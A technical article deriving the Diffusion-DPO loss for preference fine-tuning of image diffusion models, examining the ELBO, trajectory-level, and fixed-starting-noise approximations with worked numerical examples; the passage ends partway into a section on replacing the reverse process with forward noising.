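# The likelihood approximations behind Diffusion-DPO and whether they are sound

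## Preference optimization and the likelihood a diffusion model cannot compute

Diffusion-DPO fine-tunes image generators on human preferences. It trains on pairs of images for the same text prompt, with a label showing which image a person preferred. Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced it in 2023, adapting direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for language models published earlier that year. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied Diffusion-DPO to their large base models.

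DPO uses the probability that a model assigns to an output. A language model can compute this probability exactly, but a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many small steps, cannot. Wallace and colleagues therefore replaced the probability with other quantities through a series of substitutions. The resulting loss (the number that training minimizes) contains no image probabilities and compares only the errors a network makes when it estimates the noise in a corrupted image. Whether this loss still achieves what DPO is meant to achieve depends on how much is lost in each substitution. Assessing that requires the derivation of DPO and an account of what a diffusion model can and cannot compute about an image.

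### From preferences to a logistic loss

Write $c$ for the prompt, $x^w$ for the preferred image of a pair (the winner) and $x^l$ for the rejected one (the loser). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every output has a hidden score $r(c,x)$, its reward, and the probability that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the difference of the scores:

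$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. (Later, $\sigma_t$ denotes an amount of noise and is unrelated to this function.) The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about people and can be wrong. For example, it rules out a group that mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. DPO and Diffusion-DPO both make the same assumption.

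The next ingredient is a goal for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach that DPO was meant to simplify, engineers fit a reward model to the labels and then train the generator to score well on it without straying far from where it started:

$$\max_{p}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

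The policy, $p$, is the model being trained, and the reference model, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of its starting point. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log p - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's outputs; it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly a penalty on this divergence ties the policy to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that a reward model is accurate only near the kind of output it was fitted on, and that a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

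This maximization has a solution in closed form. Write the reward as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and pull it into the logarithm of the KL term. The objective becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*) + \beta\log Z(c),$$

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}.$$

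$Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that brings the KL divergence to zero, which is $p^*$. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(c)$. The formula is of little practical use because $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible output.

DPO gets around $Z(c)$ by reading the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

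$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c).$$

Substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model. Winner and loser answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(c)$ appears in both rewards and drops out of the difference. The reward has gone too, and the preference probability now contains only the two models. Call $\log p_\theta(x\mid c) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)$ the log-ratio of an output, the amount by which training has made it more probable ($\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters). The margin $m_\theta$ is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, and the DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the observed labels:

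$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,x^w,x^l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, m_\theta(x^w,x^l)\big)\Big].$$

Every step so far is exact. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the substitution can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This term affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

Suppose there are only two possible images, A and B. The reference model produces each half the time, the reward of A exceeds that of B by 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The optimal policy favors A by a factor of $e^{2}\approx 7.39$, so it produces A with probability 0.881 and B with probability 0.119. The log-ratios are $\log(0.881/0.5) = 0.566$ and $\log(0.119/0.5) = -1.434$. The margin between them is 2, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 1, the original reward gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73.1% of people then prefer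 A. The optimal policy depends strongly on $\beta$. It would produce A only 55% of the time at $\beta = 5$, and practically always at $\beta = 0.1$.

Now take a policy partway through training, with A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. Its log-ratios are 0.182 and −0.223, the margin is 0.405, and the loss on a pair that A won is $-\log\sigma(0.203) = 0.597$. At the start of training every margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$. If 73.1% of the labels favor A, the average loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 2. This is no accident. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, point out, the logistic loss equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence between the frequency of the labels and the win probability that the model predicts. (With a single label for the pair there is no such minimum: the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.)

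Two features of the loss matter for everything after this. It depends on the difference of the log-ratios and not on either one. A margin of 2 can come from log-ratios of 1 and −1, but equally from −1 and −3, in which case training has made both images less probable than before. And the update it produces for one pair needs the gradient of both log-probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x^w\mid c) - \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x^l\mid c)\big].$$

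The factor $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ is close to 1 when the policy ranks a pair badly wrong and close to 0 when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that language models could degenerate without this factor.

For a language model the log-probabilities are easy to get. The model writes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

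$$\log p_\theta(x\mid c) = \sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A text whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has log-probability $-0.693 - 1.609 - 0.105 = -2.408$. This sum is exact, the network computes all its terms in one pass, and backpropagation gives its gradient.

### How a diffusion model arrives at an image

A diffusion model consists of a fixed procedure that destroys images and a learned one that makes them. The fixed procedure is the forward process $q$. It adds Gaussian noise to an image $x_0$ over $T$ steps, typically about 1,000, and so produces ever noisier versions $x_1,\dots,x_T$. There is no need to go through the steps one by one, because the sum of many Gaussian disturbances is again Gaussian:

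$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a list of independent draws from a standard Gaussian, one for each number in the image. As $t$ grows, the factor $\alpha_t$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 and the noise level $\sigma_t$ rises from 0, so $x_T$ is almost pure noise. The designers choose both sequences in advance. For a single pixel of value 1, with $\alpha_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$ and a noise draw of 0.5, the noisy pixel is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$.

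The reverse process goes the other way. It draws $x_T$ from a standard Gaussian and then takes $T$ random steps, each of them Gaussian with a mean that depends on a neural network:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t),\, s_t^2 I\big).$$

The variance $s_t^2$ is fixed. (Each step also depends on the prompt; the formulas from here on mostly leave $c$ out.) The network does not output the mean itself. It outputs $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, an estimate of the noise in $x_t$, and the mean follows by subtracting a fraction of that estimate:

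$$\mu_\theta(x_t,t) = \frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}\left(x_t - \frac{g^2(t)}{\sigma_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right),$$

where $g^2(t)$ is the noise variance that the forward process adds at step $t$, as against $\sigma_t^2$, the total so far. Gaussian steps are themselves a modeling choice. Lai and colleagues explain that the true reverse of a noising step is close to Gaussian only when the step is small, which is one reason for taking so many.

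Training is a regression problem. Each step draws an image from the training data, a noise level $t$ and a noise vector $\epsilon$, combines them to form $x_t$, and updates the network to reduce the denoising error, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. If the network estimates 0.3 for the pixel above, where the true noise was 0.5, the squared difference is 0.04. Even a perfect network has some error, because many clean images could have led to the same $x_t$, and the best prediction is the average of the noise over all of them.

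So where does the probability of an image come in? For a complete trajectory, meaning an image together with all its noisy versions, the model gives a density (the continuous counterpart of a probability) that is easy to write down as a product of Gaussians:

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T}) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t).$$

DPO, however, needs the density of $x_0$ alone, and infinitely many trajectories can end in the same image. All of them count:

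$$p_\theta(x_0) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,dx_{1:T}.$$

The integral has no closed form because each step passes through a neural network. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on compressed images of 16,384 numbers each, so with 1,000 steps the integral also covers about 16 million variables. Estimating the likelihood by running the reverse process many times and measuring how densely the results fall around $x_0$ is impractical too, because practically no run would land near it.

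The integral over trajectories does not cancel from the DPO margin, because it takes a different value for every image. DPO could still be used with a generative model whose density is known only up to a constant, since a constant common to winner and loser cancels just as $Z(c)$ did.

### The evidence lower bound

The standard way around the integral is to look only at trajectories that have a chance of ending in the given image, and the forward process supplies them: start from $x_0$ and add noise. Multiply and divide by the density of those trajectories, and the integral becomes an average over them,

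$$p_\theta(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\left[\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right].$$

This is still exact. It is also still impractical, because a few rare trajectories can dominate the average. But DPO needs the logarithm, and Jensen's inequality applies to that: the logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Hence

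$$\log p_\theta(x_0) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right] =: \mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0).$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It can be estimated well from samples because the logarithm turns the product of a thousand Gaussian factors into a sum.

How much the inequality loses can be stated exactly. The density of a trajectory is the density of its image times the density of the noisy versions given that image, $p_\theta(x_{0:T}) = p_\theta(x_0)\,p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$. The last factor is the trajectory posterior, the distribution of noisy versions from which the model would have arrived at this particular $x_0$. Put the factorization into the ELBO, and $\log p_\theta(x_0)$ comes out of the average because it does not depend on the noisy versions. What remains is a KL divergence:

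$$\log p_\theta(x_0) = \mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)}_{\text{ELBO gap}}.$$

The gap is zero only if adding noise to the image reproduces the trajectories the model would have followed to generate it. The gap depends on both the image and $\theta$, so it can change during training.

A miniature version with two trajectories instead of infinitely many makes the identity easy to check. Suppose the model reaches a certain image by route 1 with probability 0.08 and by route 2 with probability 0.02. The image then has probability 0.10 and log-probability −2.303, and the posterior puts 80% on route 1 and 20% on route 2. Let the forward process pick each route half the time. The ELBO is

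$$\tfrac12\log\tfrac{0.08}{0.5} + \tfrac12\log\tfrac{0.02}{0.5} = -2.526,$$

which falls short of the log-probability by 0.223. The KL divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) is $\tfrac12\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.8} + \tfrac12\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.2}$, also 0.223.

For a diffusion model the ELBO comes down to denoising errors. Lai and colleagues split it into a term for the final noise, which contains nothing trainable, a term for the last step to the clean image, and a sum of KL divergences between Gaussians, one per remaining step. Each of those measures how far the model's reverse step lies from the step one would take if one knew $x_0$. For small steps the result is, to a good approximation,

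$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) \approx \text{const} - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{g^2(t)}{2\sigma_t^2}\;\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2.$$

The factor $g^2(t)/(2\sigma_t^2)$ is the timestep weight, which sets how much each noise level contributes to the total. With this weight, training a network to predict noise also raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the training images. That is enough for pretraining, but DPO subtracts one log-probability from another, and the difference between two lower bounds is not in general a bound on the difference between the log-probabilities.

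### An exact likelihood at a prohibitive price

Diffusion models do have another route to a likelihood. The random reverse process has a deterministic counterpart, the probability-flow ODE, an ordinary differential equation that carries noise to images along smooth paths. In the ideal case of a perfect network its distribution agrees with that of the random process at every noise level. Each image lies on exactly one path, so there is nothing to integrate over except time. If $v_\theta$ is the velocity along the path, the change-of-variables formula gives

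$$\log p_\theta(x_0) = \log p(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(x_t,t)\,dt,$$

where the divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v_\theta$ measures how fast neighboring paths spread apart.

This is workable for measuring the likelihood of a few images but impractical for training. A numerical solver has to call the network at many points along the path, and at each point the divergence requires derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input, which implementations usually estimate with random probes. DPO then needs the gradient of the whole computation with respect to $\theta$, for both winner and loser, at every training step. Lai and colleagues add that gradients through a full sampling path can vanish or explode. Also, when the network is imperfect, the ODE and the random reverse process define slightly different distributions, so the exact likelihood under the ODE is only approximate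 for the random process.

### The finished loss

Diffusion-DPO needs four network evaluations per pair: the policy and the reference model, each on a noisy winner and a noisy loser. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, a later paper that proposes a variant of the method, derive its loss in full. For a network that predicts noise it reads

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\lambda(t)\,\big[\Delta^w - \Delta^l\big]\Big)\Big],$$

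$$\Delta^w = \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2,$$

with $\Delta^l$ the same expression for the loser. The average runs over preference pairs, over a uniformly random noise level $t$, and over the noise $\epsilon^w$ and $\epsilon^l$ added to the two images. The function $\lambda(t)$ is the timestep weight, which practitioners set to a constant. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, give a loss of the same form with the weight written $\omega_t$.

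$\Delta^w$ is negative when the policy predicts the noise in the winner better than the reference model does. The loss therefore falls when the policy's denoising error drops on the winner, and equally when it rises on the loser. Li and colleagues mention 2,500 as a value for the whole multiplier $\beta T\lambda$. Using that value, and averaging each error over the numbers in the image (which only rescales the constant), suppose that at some noise level the policy's error is 0.0998 on the winner and 0.1101 on the loser, while the reference model's errors are 0.1000 and 0.1100. Then $\Delta^w - \Delta^l = -0.0002 - 0.0001 = -0.0003$, the argument of the logistic function is 0.75, and the loss is 0.387. A policy identical to the reference model would have a loss of 0.693, so differences in the fourth decimal place of the errors can change the loss substantially.

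The expression has the outline of the DPO loss, with changes in denoising error standing where the log-ratios stood. Four replacements lead from one to the other:

1. Whole trajectories take the place of images. The reward and the KL penalty now apply to $x_{0:T}$, and the log-ratio of an image becomes the average of $\log p_\theta(x_{0:T}) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})$ over the policy's trajectory posterior.
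2. The forward process $q$ takes the place of the trajectory posterior, from which nobody knows how to sample cheaply. The density of $q$ cancels between the two models, so each averaged log-ratio becomes the policy's ELBO minus the reference model's. The margin with ELBOs in place of log-probabilities is the surrogate margin.
3. The average over noise levels and noisy images moves from inside the logistic function to outside it, again by Jensen's inequality. A training step can then make do with one random noise level per pair and one noise draw per image.
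4. A constant takes the place of the timestep weights $g^2(t)/(2\sigma_t^2)$ that the Gaussian steps call for.

Li and colleagues introduce $q$ before they move the average, while Liu and colleagues introduce it afterwards.

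## Scoring whole denoising trajectories instead of single images

Diffusion-DPO begins by restating the preference problem in terms of trajectories, whose densities the model can compute. As Lai and colleagues present it, the reward becomes a function $R(c,x_{0:T})$ of the image together with all its noisy versions. The people who labeled the pairs saw only the images, so each image still needs a reward of its own. It gets the average of $R$ over the trajectory posterior:

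$$r(c,x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)}\big[R(c,x_{0:T})\big].$$

Under this definition, if $R$ depends on the denoising trajectory as well as the image, an image's reward changes as the policy trains, even though its label stays the same. This doesn't happen if $R$ depends only on $x_0$, because the averaging then has no effect.

The KL penalty moves to trajectories as well, and the goal of training becomes

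$$\max_{p}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{p(x_{0:T})}\big[R(c,x_{0:T})\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})\big).$$

To compare this with the old goal, factorize the density of a trajectory into $p(x_0)\,p(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$, as for the ELBO gap. Do this for both models, take the logarithm of the ratio, and average over the policy's trajectories. The result is the chain rule for KL divergences:

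$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{0:T})\|p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_0)\|p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\|p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is never negative because it is an average of KL divergences. The reward term is unchanged, because averaging $R$ over all trajectories is the same as averaging first over the trajectories that lead to each image and then over images. The new objective therefore equals the old one minus $\beta$ times the last term for every policy. This makes it a lower bound on the old objective, and the two are equal only if the policy and the reference model have the same distribution over the trajectories that lead to each image.

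Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, use the same inequality in a method that fine-tunes image generators by reinforcement learning. They would have preferred to penalize only the final image, but that penalty has no closed form, so they penalized the whole trajectory. A language model's penalty also covers a whole sequence, but all the tokens in it are part of the output, whereas the noisy versions of an image are not. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, describe Diffusion-DPO as making the same substitution and interpret the resulting loss as minimizing a forward KL divergence between trajectory distributions.

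In reinforcement learning, the lower bound guarantees that a policy's value on the image objective is at least its value on the trajectory objective. The bound is less useful for DPO, which never evaluates either objective. DPO uses only the formula for the best policy, solved for the reward, and a bound on the objective doesn't establish whether that formula still gives the right margin.

### The loss for trajectories

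With $p^*$ now standing for the best trajectory distribution, the algebra is the same as for images and gives

$$R(c,x_{0:T}) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c).$$

Average this over the routes to the winner and over the routes to the loser, put both averages into the Bradley-Terry model, and $Z(c)$ drops out of the difference as before. With the policy in place of $p^*$, the loss is

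$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{traj}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[A_\theta(x_0^w) - A_\theta(x_0^l)]\big)\Big],\qquad A_\theta(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})}\right].$$

For a given trajectory the logarithm is easy to compute, because it splits into one term per denoising step:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}.$$

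The density of the starting noise $x_T$ does not appear in the sum. Both models draw $x_T$ from the same standard Gaussian, so it cancels. (The average over the trajectory posterior is left for the next replacement.)

### How the margin changes

$A_\theta(x_0)$ stands where the log-ratio of an image stood in DPO. The factorization that gave the chain rule also gives the exact relation between the two, this time for one image at a time:

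$$A_\theta(x_0) = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)}}_{\text{log-ratio of the image}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)}_{\text{change of route}}.$$

Scoring whole trajectories overstates each image's log-ratio by the amount that training has changed the denoising paths leading to it. DPO computes a margin by subtracting the loser's log-ratio from the winner's, and the difference between two overstated numbers can be too high or too low. If the trajectory margin overstates the true margin for some pair, swapping the labels changes the sign of both margins, so the trajectory margin then understates the true one for the same policy. The trajectory margin is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true margin in general.

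The error can reverse the ranking. For example, a diffusion model might have one denoising step, two equally likely starting noises and two possible images, A and B. From either noise, the reference model produces A half the time. A policy partway through training produces A with probability 0.9 from noise 1 and never from noise 2. Overall, it produces A 45% of the time and B 55%, so the log-ratios are $\log 0.9 = -0.105$ for A and $\log 1.1 = 0.095$ for B. If A is the winner, the true margin is −0.201, and the policy has moved in the wrong direction.

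In the trajectory version, the policy reaches A only from noise 1, with log-ratio $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588$. Of its trajectories that end at B, one in eleven starts from noise 1, with log-ratio $\log(0.1/0.5) = -1.609$, and the rest start from noise 2, with log-ratio $\log(1/0.5) = 0.693$. The average for B is 0.484. The trajectory margin is +0.104, so the loss treats the pair as correctly ranked. The discrepancy with the image-level margin comes entirely from the change of route, which adds 0.693 to A's log-ratio and 0.389 to B's.

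### Rewards that depend only on the finished image

There is a good reply to this. People judge finished images, so the natural choice is a reward that depends on $x_0$ alone, and with that choice the best trajectory distribution factorizes:

$$p^*(x_{0:T}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}}_{\text{the image distribution DPO wants}}\;\times\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0).$$

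The images follow exactly the distribution that ordinary DPO aims for, and the routes to each image are distributed as in the reference model. The extra KL term is zero for both winner and loser, the trajectory margin equals the true margin, and the lower bound on the objective becomes an equality. In *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in continuous time that the best fine-tuned process preserves the pretrained process's bridges, their term for the distribution of routes to a given endpoint.

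This settles the matter for an algorithm that maximizes the trajectory objective, since the objective has only one best distribution. It doesn't fully settle it for the DPO loss, which depends on the policy only through differences of $A_\theta$, because many policies can share the same differences. In the earlier two-image example, the reward gap was 1 and $\beta$ was 0.5, so the right margin was 2 and the best policy produced A with probability 0.881. With the same values in the miniature model, a policy that always produces A from noise 1, and produces it with probability 0.873 from noise 2, also has a trajectory margin of 2. Its loss is the same, but it produces A 94% of the time overall. Its true margin is 2.69, and the trajectory margin misses the excess because the policy now reaches B only from noise 2. The trajectory objective would rank this policy below the best one, but the labels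 can't distinguish them. The policy DPO is meant to find is therefore only one of the policies that minimize the loss.

### The starting noise

The factorization of $p^*$ has a further consequence. It implies a distribution over the starting noise, which one finds by averaging over everything that happens after $x_T$:

$$p^*(x_T) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_T)\,\frac{Z(x_T)}{Z},\qquad Z(x_T) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid x_T)}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\big].$$

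Starting noise from which the reference model tends to reach good images has to become more common. Uehara and colleagues accept this and learn the starting distribution as well as the denoising process. Their method fits a function that predicts the reward from the starting noise, trains a second process to generate better starting noise, and then fine-tunes the model. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024), which develops the mathematics of this approach, contrasts it with the standard control setting, where the initial distribution is fixed.

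Diffusion-DPO does nothing of the kind. The policy draws $x_T$ from a standard Gaussian before and after training, and the sum over denoising steps relies on that. Under this restriction the best policy can only improve on what follows each starting noise separately. For each $x_T$ it reweights the images by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x_T)$, where the unrestricted optimum divides by the common constant $Z$. Averaged over starting noises, the images then follow

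$$p_{\mathrm{fixed}}(x_0) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_T\mid x_0)}\left[\frac{1}{Z(x_T)}\right].$$

The last factor should be the same for all images, but in general it is not. It is small for images that mostly come from promising noises. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls this the initial value function bias, where the value function is that of the corresponding control problem, $-\log Z(x_T)$.

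The miniature model shows its size. Keep the reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, but let the reference model's output depend on the noise: A with probability 0.9 from noise 1 and 0.1 from noise 2. It still produces A half the time overall. Fine-tuning raises 0.9 to 0.985 and 0.1 to 0.451, and A ends up at 0.718 instead of 0.881. To reach 0.881 with these two probabilities, the policy would have to start from noise 1 in 80% of cases. The bias grows with the influence of the noise on the image:

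| Reference: A from noise 1 | Reference: A from noise 2 | A at the optimum with fixed noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.881 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.853 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.718 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

In the last row, the noise determines the image completely, and fine-tuning achieves nothing. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues observe the same thing about deterministic samplers in general.

The restriction affects DPO through the normalizing constant. Solving the formula for the restricted optimum for the reward gives a term $\beta\log Z(c,x_T)$ instead of $\beta\log Z(c)$. This term no longer cancels, because the winner and loser share a prompt but not a starting noise. In the example, the policy with probabilities 0.985 and 0.451 is the best available on the trajectory objective, yet its average trajectory log-ratios are 0.535 for A and −0.531 for B. Multiplied by $\beta$, the margin of 1.066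 implies a reward gap of 0.53, but the actual gap is 1. Training on the trajectory loss would therefore move the policy away from that optimum. Optimizing the objective directly and training on the DPO loss now have different solutions, although they are equivalent in ordinary DPO.

### When the image forgets the noise

None of this is a problem if $x_0$ and $x_T$ are independent under the reference model. $Z(x_T)$ is then the same for every starting noise, so it cancels again. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a generative process memoryless, and ask how much noise a sampler has to add during generation to make its output independent of the starting noise.

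Many samplers can use the same trained network. They differ in how much fresh noise they inject at each step, but with a perfect network and small steps they all produce the same distribution of images. DDPM, the standard stochastic sampler, injects as much variance as the forward process added, $g^2(t)$. DDIM, a widely used alternative, commonly injects none. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the DDPM amount makes the process memoryless. In continuous time, this noise is very strong at the start, where it scrambles $x_T$, and almost zero near the finished image.

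With a perfect network, DDPM sampling is the forward process run backwards, so $x_0$ and $x_T$ are as closely related as they are in $x_T = \alpha_T x_0 + \sigma_T\epsilon$. Designers choose $\alpha_T$ close to zero, so $x_T$ retains little of the image. In a simple case, the small remaining correlation has little effect. Let $x_0$ be a single pixel with a standard Gaussian distribution and correlation $\rho$ with the starting noise, and let the reward be $k x_0$. The ideal fine-tuned model shifts the mean of the pixel by $k/\beta$. With fixed starting noise, the shift is $(1-\rho^2)\,k/\beta$. A correlation of 0.1 therefore reduces the shift by 1%, and a correlation of 0.01 reduces it by 0.01%.

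Noise obscures a whole image less than it obscures a single pixel. If 4,096 pixels share a common brightness, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of 64 and leaves the brightness unchanged. At $\alpha_T = 0.01$, each pixel on its own is practically independent of $x_T$, but the average of the noisy pixels still has a correlation of about 0.54 with the brightness of the clean image. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the noise schedule and on the feature people are judging.

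In *Linear-DPO*, Li and colleagues derive Diffusion-DPO using reverse steps with variance $g^2(t)$, which is the memoryless choice that the argument from endpoint rewards needs. Their extension to flow-matching models needs more care. These models generate images deterministically, so they have no step probabilities to compare, and Li and colleagues replace the deterministic process with a random one that has the same distribution at every noise level. This construction works for any amount of injected noise, but the argument from endpoint rewards still needs the memoryless amount, which is $g^2(t) = 2t/(1-t)$ for a model that mixes image and noise in the proportions $1-t$ and $t$.

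### Stochastic training, deterministic sampling

Most people generate images with deterministic samplers because they are faster, and the argument can still hold for these samplers. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a network fine-tuned to the optimum under the memoryless schedule can then run with any amount of injected noise, including none, and still produce images from the intended distribution. They also prove that no other schedule in their family of processes allows this. In a one-dimensional demonstration, fine-tuning with a constant noise level gave visibly wrong distributions, while the memoryless schedule gave the right one. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) more cautiously calls the schedule a sufficient condition, and gives a training loss for other schedules too.

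The guarantee assumes a perfect network and very small steps, and real models fall short of both. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested a text-to-image flow model before any fine-tuning, using ClipScore to measure how well its images matched their prompts (higher is better). The model scored 24.2 with memoryless sampling and 28.3 with deterministic sampling, though in theory the two should have been equal. Training a policy on one sampler's probabilities and using it with another therefore introduces a discrepancy that changing the loss cannot remove.

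The same experiments include a DPO baseline, which barely changed the model, scoring 24.1 with memoryless sampling and 27.8 with deterministic sampling. Adjoint Matching, the method the paper proposes, reached 30.6 and 31.7, but its images were much less varied. DPO's result should not be attributed to the starting noise, because the baseline also used the memoryless schedule and, unlike Adjoint Matching, had no access to the gradient of a reward model. The comparison matched the methods by running time, and its results are better evidence of the value of that gradient than of the merits of the trajectory loss.

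*Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) takes the opposite approach and builds the deterministic sampler into training, to avoid an intractable average over the trajectory posterior. If each starting noise leads to exactly one image, then each image has exactly one trajectory, which can be recovered approximately by running DDIM backwards from the image. But a deterministic sampler is the case in the last row of the table above, where the noise fixes the image and the KL-penalized objective leaves the reference model unchanged. Each step density also becomes an infinitely narrow spike, and the ratio of two spikes in different places has no useful logarithm. The paper gets around this by keeping some noise in the formulas while deriving the loss. Its trajectories may well be more accurate, but the theory that connects a trajectory loss to the image distribution DPO targets does not cover the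 deterministic sampler that produces them.

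## Replacing the model's reverse process with the forward noising process

The trajectory loss still contains an average over the trajectory posterior. Sampling from this distribution would mean starting from the finished image and drawing a slightly noisier version by Bayes' rule:

$$p_\theta(x_1\mid x_0) = \frac{p_\theta(x_0\mid x_1)\,p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_0)}.$$

The factor $p_\theta(x_0\mid x_1)$ is a single Gaussian denoising step. The other two densities are intractable integrals over everything that came earlier in generation.

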